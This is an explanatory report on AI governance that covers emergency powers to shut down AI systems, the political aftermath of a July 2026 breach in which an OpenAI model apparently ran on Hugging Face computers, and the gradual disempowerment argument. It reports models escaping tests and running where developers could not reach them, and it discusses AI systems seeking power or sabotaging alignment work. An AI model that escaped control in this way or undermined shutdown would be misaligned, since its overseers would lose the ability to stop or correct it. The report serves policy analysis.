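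Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 depends less on who caused the emergency. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include disruption to energy supplies or electronic communications. The need must be urgent, and existing laws must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, and they lapse within 30 days.

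These powers could probably provide the legal basis for an order to shut down a British data centre. But ministers did not use them even for COVID-19, so nobody knows how well they would work in an AI emergency, and a British order could not shut down a data centre in Virginia. The powers are also poorly suited to a quiet loss of control, because a government would struggle to describe years of growing dependence on AI as an urgent event, and regulations that last 30 days are too short for a reform that takes three years.

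New laws may fill some of these gaps, though Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. According to DW, a bill backed by US congressman Ted Lieu would have the affected company disable or slow the technical processes behind a rogue model. That is the third of the six steps, and it helps only while the company still controls the computers.

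### What a forced withdrawal shows about speed

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again 19 days later, on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes this as part of what is in practice a licensing system. A separate executive order that month, which set up a voluntary framework for government access to new models, had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

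The withdrawal is good evidence that the US government can act against a known AI company without waiting for a new law. Officials needed a legal tool that the company would obey, and Anthropic had its own servers, its own staff and a business to protect. They did not need to find the models or take over a data centre. The withdrawal is weaker evidence that the government could stop every copy of a model in an emergency, because a company can withdraw a model from customers and still run it internally. OpenAI's trouble in July began with internal use.

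If an AI system has escaped, there may be nobody who can carry out such an order. The developer may want to help but have no access to the computers, as in Brown's example, and the owner of the computers may not know that the system is there. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so even a willing company can't stop one by switching off a single machine. OpenAI hopes to develop "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which could remove the delay while people decide. But those procedures would work only on computers that OpenAI could reach, and in July its staff overlooked a running version of the research model on such computers for days.

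## Whether a visible incident brings political action: the months after July 2026

New laws could fill many of the gaps that RAND's players and the Brown study found. People who work on AI policy often assume that governments will pass such laws only after an incident frightens them. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of this assumption so far, because it was public and a leading AI company admitted responsibility. By early December the breach had helped produce many statements and proposals, but Congress had not passed a law to control advanced AI.

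### Why some disasters change the law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he calls potential focusing events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), an article Birkland co-wrote, gives his definition. The event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of harm, to a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether an event will change anything.

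Some visible incidents bring political action. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months later. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress overhauled aviation security in ten weeks. School shootings in the United States get as much attention as almost any event, yet they seldom change the law, because each side of the gun debate uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem.

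The term "focusing event" comes from another political scientist, John Kingdon, whose theory helps explain the difference. Kingdon argued that policy changes when three things come together: a recognised problem, a solution already worked out, and politicians willing to adopt it. A disaster supplies only the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event is usually not enough, and opportunities tend to open as experience of similar events accumulates. They also warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone has learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing institutions.

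The July breach fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unprecedented, and politicians and the public learned of OpenAI's role at about the same time. But it did little damage, and the direct victims were technology companies, which don't attract much sympathy.

### Creeping crises and the Post Office scandal

A slow loss of control would not meet the definition, which requires the event to be sudden. It would more likely be a creeping crisis, which *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) describes as a threat that builds over a long period, is foreshadowed by smaller events and receives too little action. Antibiotic resistance is one of the paper's examples.

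The authorities have plenty of time to respond to such a crisis, and they often waste it. Its symptoms appear in different places and forms, so officials may not see that they have a common cause. Experts worry while the public feels no urgency. Dealing well with one symptom can make things worse, because people stop paying attention while the threat continues to grow. Boin and colleagues note that the Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, four years after the CDC's first report of the disease.

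The British Post Office scandal followed a similar course. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The software sometimes reported that money was missing when it wasn't, and prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, treated the shortfalls as theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people over about 16 years, but each case looked like the work of one dishonest branch manager.

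The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven managers in 2009. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Four years later, most of the convictions still stood. In the first week of January 2024, the broadcaster ITV showed a drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. The prime minister promised legislation on 10 January, and an Act that quashed most of the convictions became law on 24 May.

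The drama made millions of viewers care about existing evidence about the software, though it added none. The timing also helped, because a public inquiry was under way and a general election was approaching. The Act dealt with the injustice that viewers had seen, but it left in place the legal presumption that a computer is working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which had made it so hard for the managers to defend themselves.

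### The dispute over warning shots

Many people concerned about AI expect a warning shot to bring political action, as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did. Executives at AI companies are planning on this assumption, and Paul Christiano doubted in 2019 that societies would pay for prevention without a warning shot.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are much more pessimistic. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they argue that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster will probably involve a weaker AI. Companies could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping make a biological weapon, for example, they might conclude that models need to be more intelligent so they can recognise tricks.

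Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people respond well to shocks. Their main example is COVID-19. Experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks, and after 2020 many thought a leak might have started the pandemic. They argue that this possibility alone should have ended the riskiest virus experiments, but in August 2025 such research continued around the world with few restrictions. They accept that a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but only if officials in several governments already wanted a ban and had prepared for it.

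The AI researcher David Krueger thinks political action on AI does not require a disaster. He argues that most people are inattentive to the danger rather than indifferent to it, and that public statements or fairly harmless incidents can get their attention. Job losses could also create the political will to act. He considers most comparisons with past disasters misleading, because politicians could usually wait safely for those to happen before acting. An AI catastrophe could kill the politicians too, so once they understand this they should treat it as seriously as a possible war. He prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one.

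The nuclear comparison supports only half of his case. Governments grasped the danger early, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. But they never agreed on the details, and both went on to build thousands of weapons.

### Statements, proposals and laws

The response to the breach began within a week. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not demand an immediate slowdown.

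| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Statement |
| Early September | Senator Bernie Sanders pushes for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Federal proposal |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development | Statement |
| September | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, orders a review of the state's AI safety laws | State executive order |
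| 29 September | AI companies sign an accord at the White House to police themselves | Voluntary agreement |
| By 18 November | Newsom signs two bills on independent checks of AI systems | State law |
| 18 November | California publishes the results of its review | State proposal |
| 30 November | Amodei and OpenAI's leaders publish separate plans for limits on AI | Company proposals |

On 12 September, Amodei wrote that unless AI development slowed, rogue agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all endorsed his call to slow down, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). These statements did not require any of them to act.

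On 30 November Amodei published a more detailed plan. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and would let the government block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) concluded in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the calls since September had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement".

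By 14 September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, but some of these were meant to help the industry grow. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members were far from a consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. In December bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the new Congress convenes in January.

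California went further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two bills that Newsom had recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The recommendations of 18 November would add safety standards for all AI developers, testing at every stage from training to deployment, wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

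These recommendations are not law, and Newsom is about to leave office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A state power to order shutdowns would fill a gap in California's existing law, but it would not cover systems beyond the state's reach.

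Four and a half months is a short time in which to judge any of this, since Congress took almost four times as long to act after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

### How much of this the breach caused

Several of these ideas predate the breach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the pressure for government action back to April, when Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Six days later Amodei called in an essay for binding rules modelled on aviation safety, with technical testing of the most advanced models. California legislators had introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in early 2025.

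Even "Pacing the Frontier", published a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, may have been less of a response to it than the timing suggests. OpenAI helped shape the wording, and collecting more than a thousand signatures from rival companies probably took more than a week.

Pressure for political action was also growing for other reasons. Data centres were unpopular, and Berkowitz noted that Amodei's September essay appeared less than two months before the midterm elections, and that legislators had realised they could win support by cracking down on AI. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. We cannot tell from these figures how much the breach changed public opinion.

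The breach had some influence. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and soon afterwards he spoke publicly about slowing development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that many people became far more alarmed as they learned more about it. The breach is probably also one reason for California's new interest in containment, although Newsom's office referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests. That fits the finding that opportunities for new laws come from an accumulation of events. The breach probably sped up existing plans and made them more acceptable, but some might well have gone ahead without it.

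None of the predictions about warning shots did especially well. Krueger was right that an incident could get politicians' attention without killing anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that people had answered earlier warning signs with a "collective shrug". That is no longer a fair description, since senators now discuss banning superintelligence. But they also expected a shock to mostly help people who had already prepared a response, and the two California laws are consistent with that. Congress has so far not acted, though some people hoped a visible incident would be enough.

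### The case against the proposals

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, is the most prominent opponent. In September he argued that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would catch up, and he challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they meant what they wrote. Amodei accepts part of the argument about China and says democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

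The companies have met Sacks's challenge to a small extent, with delays that cost money but fall far short of a sustained slowdown. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days.

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators, while businesses that adapt small models for their own use cannot. This is a reasonable objection to rules that apply to everyone, and California would have to take account of it in its proposed standards for all developers. It has less force against Amodei's plan, which targets companies developing the most advanced models. Exempting everyone else is also risky, because people can download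 smaller models and remove their safeguards.

AI companies have also damaged their own case. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October, and one of them accused the company of "hiding the ball". Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews. Lawmakers in both parties also complained that executives kept switching between promises of prosperity and warnings of doom. A visible incident may have less political effect when the companies explaining it also caused it.

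### Planning for a worse incident

Company executives expect a more serious incident to change the politics. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately worked through what might happen if an AI catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and many people in the industry expect a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it prepares for many scenarios and treats none as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

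According to Curi, executives believe that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the measures that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. In Kingdon's terms, they are preparing the solution before the problem arrives. This is sensible, since a law drafted in a panic may be a bad one, but it might also give the companies more influence over the response than anyone else. Politicians could also choose Sanders's ban or the kill-switch bill sponsored by Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. The kill switch already has support from both parties and some of the industry.

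### Whether any of this would help against a slow loss of influence

Almost all the proposals are designed to prevent or stop another incident like July's by testing models, watching developers, reporting incidents or switching systems off. Like California's existing reporting rules, they would not address a ministry's growing dependence on an AI adviser that never misbehaved. Auditors would approve the adviser, and nobody would have grounds to order a shutdown. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would not address this dependence either, because it defined an AI catastrophe as an event that kills at least 50 people.

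Slower development would help somewhat by giving people more time. In the earlier invented example, AI's share of key decisions doubled every year, so a three-year reform had to start before the share reached 8% to finish before it reached the irreversible level of 64%. If the share doubled every 18 months instead, it would take nine years to reach 64%, and the reform could start at any time before year 6, when the share would be 16%. But slowing the development of new models may not slow adoption, because organisations could keep handing over decisions to the AI they already have.

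Two proposals address gradual change more directly. California's cap on recursive self-improvement would keep people involved in AI research, where companies are already handing work to AI. Altman and Brockman propose limits on intelligence, arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. Neither proposal would apply to a bank or a ministry that gradually handed its decisions to today's models.

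In June, before the breach, Anthropic had proposed measures to address slower economic disruption. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger social safety net. These would protect people's incomes, but people can have a secure income and still have little say in how their country is run.

Action prompted by a visible incident could even make the slow problem harder to raise. If Congress passed a kill-switch law after a major cyberattack, many politicians would feel that they had dealt with AI, as Boin and colleagues would predict. But the law might also create an office with technical staff and a legal right to information from companies, and that office could later study slow changes too. This would depend largely on whether legislators included that task in the office's duties, and a cyberattack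 would give them little reason to think of it.

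## The gradual disempowerment argument

Most of the laws politicians proposed after July 2026 are meant to stop AI systems from misbehaving. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them, and AI could remove that need. People would then gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, eventually for good.

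Much of the later writing on slow loss of control starts from this paper. Its six authors include AI researchers Jan Kulveit and David Krueger, and University of Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud.

### The premises

The argument begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. Wars and pollution are exceptions, but *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

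The second premise explains why. People have some direct control through their votes and purchases. They also have influence because institutions can't work without them. An army needs soldiers, a treasury needs taxpayers and a newspaper needs readers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud noted that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. If a government's nurses, engineers and police all stayed at home, it would be in trouble the same day, whereas it can disregard an unhappy voter until the next election.

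AI then removes the need for people as it becomes better and cheaper than them at one kind of work after another. Competition makes AI hard to refuse. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a human surgeon, a hospital that keeps the surgeon looks reckless, even if its managers would rather employ people. A company that keeps its staff loses customers to one that replaces them with AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces, and warns that people may have given up their authority before anyone notices that their control has declined.

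The last premise is that losses in one area cause losses in the others. A company with few workers and enormous profits has more influence over politicians, who may then relax the rules that slow automation. Its media products can make the change seem normal, and people who think it is normal won't vote against it.

The least familiar part of the argument is about culture. In the past, a society whose customs stopped its members from working, fighting or having children tended to die out or be conquered. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. If machines do the work and the fighting, a society can adopt ideas that are terrible for people and still remain rich and powerful.

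*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI is not enough to meet this test, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the job back.

### Why no AI has to seek power

In the gradual disempowerment argument, AI systems can be entirely obedient, because the trouble comes from the goals of the organisations that use them. This differs from Paul Christiano's "bang" scenario, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves. Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and creators know it is bad, but creators who make something more useful get fewer views. If every creator had a perfectly obedient AI, they would probably use it to make more effective clickbait.

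*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found something similar in simulations in which an AI assistant helped one person while another was present. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and serve its user's goal, it reduced the bystander's power in 96% of the simulated settings. When it tried to increase its user's range of options, the figure was 27%. The simulated worlds were very simple, so these percentages can't be applied to real economies, but the results show that an assistant can disempower someone without aiming to.

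Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, doubts that the argument works if AI is truly aligned, meaning it reliably serves its users' interests. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he finds the argument most distinctive when AI is slightly misaligned, so that it does not seek power but is not fully truthful either. He also suspects this condition would not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. They would either solve the problem or, if they were sabotaging the work, turn out to be seeking power after all.

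### Which premises have evidence

The first two premises have some support from history. Duvenaud cites political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s. Armies with muskets needed many trained soldiers, and the elites accepted this education because they would otherwise lose wars. If military need helped give ordinary people power, they might lose some of it when armies no longer need them.

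Oil-rich states are the usual modern comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia's citizens have very little political power. Norway is also oil-rich but is still a democracy, which Duvenaud attributes to a strong democratic government that could commit to sharing the money. A government's need for its citizens is therefore only one of the things that keep it answerable to them. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, overstates when it claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. Many Saudis live comfortably but have little say in how their country is run, which is closer to what gradual disempowerment might look like.

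The claim that AI will remove the need for people is a forecast. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, modelled an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and found that the share of national income going to workers falls towards zero. This result follows from his assumption about what computers can do, not from observation. So far, employment studies have found no effect on that scale.

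Plenty of evidence shows that companies copy competitors who save money, but much less shows that this will push people out of the decisions that matter most. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, describes this possibility conditionally: if teams of people and AI worked more efficiently but produced work that reflected human values less well, they could displace people working alone.

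Nobody has observed the full cycle in which economic, cultural and political losses worsen one another. Duvenaud's best example of the cultural part is the public reaction when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025. Many users had formed intense relationships with the model, and the company gave in to the outcry. He accepts that this was not disempowerment, since people wanted the model and got it. The episode is reasonable evidence that people will campaign for resources to go to an AI system, which is one small part of the cycle.

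### A state that stops living on wages

Government revenue can illustrate the argument with numbers. The economists Korinek and Lockwood write in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that rich countries rely mainly on taxing labour income. Suppose a country raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. One rough measure of its citizens' bargaining power is how much wage tax the government would lose if every worker went on strike for a month.

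| Stage | Tax on wages ($ billion) | Tax on AI and other capital ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Wage tax lost in a one-month strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before automation | 80 | 20 | 100 | $6.7 billion, or 6.7% of revenue |
| 2. Firms replace staff | 60 | 30 | 90 | $5 billion, or 5.6% |
| 3. The government taxes AI revenue | 40 | 80 | 120 | $3.3 billion, or 2.8% |
| 4. AI does nearly all the work | 6 | 194 | 200 | $0.5 billion, or 0.25% |

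These figures are invented, and they understate workers' power in stage 1, when a general strike would also shut down businesses. At that stage, the government has selfish reasons to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work, and it loses revenue when anyone emigrates.

In stage 2 the government runs short of money even if the economy is growing. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) explores one reason. A foreign company supplies the AI, charges local firms a licence fee that they deduct from their taxable profits, and books its own profit abroad, so the government collects almost no corporation tax on that profit. A tax on robots is easy to collect, but most of the lasting profit comes from the AI.

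The government might try to save money by automating its services. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) modelled this for the European Union. In its main scenario, if public services expanded with demand, further automation of the public sector worsened the finances of 25 of the 27 member states, because the lost labour taxes outweighed the savings. The model assumed that everyone who wanted a job had one, so the real effect could be worse. Citizens still supply two-thirds of the revenue at this stage, but fewer of them work for the state, so fewer can refuse an improper order.

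In stage 3 the government takes good advice on tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, argue that the main burden of taxation will have to shift from labour, and in the simulation a levy on AI revenue worked best at raising money. The budget recovers and the government can afford to pay everyone a basic income, which most people would call a success. But two-thirds of the revenue now comes from AI and other capital. If one company pays a tenth of that, its threat to leave puts $8 billion a year at risk, more than twice the cost of the strike.

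By stage 4, citizens can still vote, but they have little other leverage over the government. A month-long strike would cost it 0.25% of its revenue. Duvenaud expects people who live on a basic income to spend much of their time lobbying for a larger one, since they have no other way to get ahead. This would give the government a reason to restrict protest, and it would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. During the pandemic, Canadian truckers protested by parking their trucks in the capital for weeks, but people in an automated economy couldn't do this because they wouldn't have trucks.

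The outcome also depends on who owns the AI. If citizens own it through a public fund, they at least have a legal claim to the income. If AI systems come to own capital themselves, they may absorb a growing share of the economy's resources, and Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on what people consume may then raise too little. They compare taxing such systems to harvesting, because a government that takes too much now leaves less to grow for later. Their approach assumes that people can still collect the tax.

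*Position* argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. But a government that no longer needed its citizens would still want tax revenue. It would lose its reason to spend that revenue on them, which a new tax would not restore.

### Why a response would be difficult

Investigators could trace the Hugging Face break-in to particular agents, but the tax example has no culprit. Firms cut their costs, the finance ministry closed a deficit, and citizens accepted a better income. Nobody broke a rule or gave an order that a court could overturn.

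Nearly every step also brings benefits. 80,000 Hours says the first organisations to adopt AI "experience success", and their competitors follow. Duvenaud thinks goods and services could become far cheaper and life could be pleasant for a long time. Anyone who raised the alarm would be asking people to give up something that worked, and the problem could easily become a creeping crisis.

There is also no agreed baseline. People have never had full control of their governments, and Duvenaud thinks their control is already weak. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that any assessment involves a judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose. Handing some decisions to AI might also be an improvement. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions away from aligned AI that would make them better, and Duvenaud agrees that a good future would probably leave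 most decisions to AI, provided people would approve of the results if asked. An official who learned that AI drafted 60% of a ministry's decisions would therefore have no accepted standard for judging whether that was too much.

The institutions that would organise a correction are at risk. Voters need honest reporting to see a trend, elections to choose a government that will reverse it, and courts to make that government's opponents comply. If journalists, candidates and judges all depend on AI, the slow change damages these institutions. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that institutions will come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, until people can no longer contest decisions. By contrast, security teams, police and newspapers all worked as well after the July break-in as before.

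### The proposed measures

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, and each works only under certain conditions.

| Measure | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Track human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics | Influence is measurable, and someone with authority acts on a bad result |
| Require human oversight | The overseers understand the decisions and can afford to overrule them |
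| Tax AI revenue progressively | The state can reach the profits and still uses them for its citizens |
| Encourage cultural norms that support human agency | People follow the norms even when ignoring them is profitable |
| Strengthen democratic processes | Politicians who might gain from weaker ones agree |
| Keep AI systems understandable | Such systems can compete with ones that nobody understands |
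| Give people AI delegates that represent their interests | The delegates are loyal, and capable enough to compete with those of companies and governments |
| Study how to align whole societies, called "ecosystem alignment" | People can agree on what to aim for, and the research produces results in time |

Their own argument gives reasons to doubt several of these conditions, including human oversight. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI's strategy and sees the share price collapse because the AI's plan was better. A law requiring every company to keep people in charge would protect that board from domestic competitors, but not from foreign ones. The stronger the competition between countries, the more these measures depend on an international agreement.

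Kulveit and colleagues first published the argument in January 2025, and emphasised then that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The list is therefore more a research agenda than a programme for government. If they are right about bargaining power, though, citizens should seek stronger democratic safeguards while governments still depend on the public, and a tax on AI should come with rules about who controls the money.

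### Whether voters would stop it

The simplest objection is that people would notice and vote for someone who promised to change course. In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic asked what would stop a politician from winning by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI. The critic asked for a story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems rather than rich shareholders or dictators.

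Duvenaud expects many politicians to campaign against automation but fail to slow it once in office, because they will have no workable way to do so without their country falling behind others. Voters would be frustrated each time. He adds that governments don't consult voters on everything, and that no country held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Recent American politics partly fits his view, since Congress has not acted despite strong public support for AI safeguards.

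The objection is strong against versions of the argument in which people visibly suffer, but much weaker against stage 3 of the tax example, where voters have more money than before and no obvious reason to complain. Their votes might count for less by the time they have a reason.

### Whether AI advisers would prevent it

A truthful AI adviser could warn people long before they noticed the problem themselves. Davidson, who makes this objection about leaders, can't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if each had an adviser that told them it was about to happen. Only a few dozen people would need to agree, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each would have a reason to keep to the agreement.

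Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons it may not be enough. Governments may not let citizens have AI that helps them organise against the government, so people might get only "hobbled civilian versions". People can also fail to prevent a disaster that they all see coming, as he thinks happened before the First World War.

Repeated dealings help less if a temporary lead can become permanent. Suppose that two countries agree to keep people in charge. Each gains 3 points a year while both keep the agreement, and 1 point a year once both have handed everything to AI. A country that breaks the agreement gains 5 points in the first year, after which the other country breaks it too. Over ten years, a country gains 30 points if both keep the agreement and 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 if it breaks it, so both should keep it. But if one year's lead were enough to stay ahead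 for good, the country that broke the agreement would gain 5 points every year, or 50 in total. Davidson's optimism is therefore reasonable unless a temporary lead can become permanent.

People may also prefer not to hear the advice. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that serves the preferences of unwise people will not make them wise. If someone doesn't want to question a cherished belief, an obedient adviser may leave it alone. An adviser that pushed people to be wiser would be influencing them deliberately, which raises the question of who was in control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models loss of control through advice alone, and casts doubt on the older idea that an AI is safe if it only answers questions.

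### Whether ownership could replace work

Davidson's economic objection is that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might keep those wages very low, and governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. The critic on LessWrong similarly argued that most shareholders receive profits even though they have little idea what their companies are doing.

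In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit (2026) replies that economists take property rights for granted. In practice, owning something often means that a state or company has recorded it in a database and the state is willing to use force to defend the claim. Owners who contribute nothing would depend on institutions that no longer needed them. He also expects AI to be able to change what people want, much as parents shape the wishes of a five-year-old, so owners might use their wealth for purposes that were not really their own.

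Duvenaud points to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections. Most of the new wealth still went to other people. The example is a better argument against complacency than against relying on ownership for protection, since by his own account the aristocrats became only slightly poorer. He concedes that people might keep a small share of a vast economy indefinitely. One of the paper's authors wrote on LessWrong that the first protection to fail would probably be the rule that AI systems have no rights of their own.

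Most people own too little capital for this protection to help them. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing labour with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any work a person can) would entrench those who are already powerful. Some economists want to spread ownership before that happens. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) reviews two such proposals: Le Grand's universal basic capital, which would give every citizen a stake, and Corneo's public wealth fund, which would collect returns on capital and share them out. Either would protect incomes better than a yearly benefit that a government could cut, although a government could also take money from a fund.

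Davidson accepts that wealth and power could become extremely concentrated. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times more likely than a world in which AI is aligned and everyone loses power anyway. If a few owners ran a country through obedient machines, that would be a tyranny but not a loss of control, since someone could still switch the machines off, though the two might differ little for a citizen who owned no shares and whose vote had no effect.

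### Whether this time is different

Past automation did not make people unnecessary. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in its commentary *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically for many years. It considers this very unlikely because it expects workers who lose their jobs to AI to find others.

Economists often support this view with the principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because each hour of typing would replace an hour of legal work worth perhaps $300. Kulveit replies that the principle depends on the lawyer being unable to do both at once. If an AI lawyer can run a second copy of itself for 10 cents an hour, a human typist has to work for less than that. The principle still holds, but nobody can live on the wage. Even at that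 wage, a person may not be worth the trouble of training and supervising. Duvenaud compares this to hiring 12-year-olds, whom few firms would want to employ even at a dollar an hour.

The historical record supports ITIF's view, which is a good guide for as long as AI can do only some of the work. But the record contains no case of a technology that could do nearly all of the work, so it can't settle the disagreement.

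### Whether there would be time to correct it

A slow loss would give people time to respond, and Davidson thinks it makes sense to leave most of the work until the problem is clearer and powerful AI can help solve it. He would first work on preventing a coup or a takeover by AI, since either may allow no second chance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption that affects how much time there is. Kulveit and colleagues, like Atoosa Kasirzadeh, suppose that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. AI needs chips, electricity and a working economy, so an interruption is quite possible, and it might make people necessary again for a while.

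Duvenaud describes a race between the decline in people's influence and improvements in coordination between countries and companies, which AI makes easier. If coordination improves before people lose their influence, they can still shape any agreement. He also suspects that the slow process would end with something faster, such as a coup by whoever controlled an automated army. People would then have less time to act than if the decline stayed gradual.

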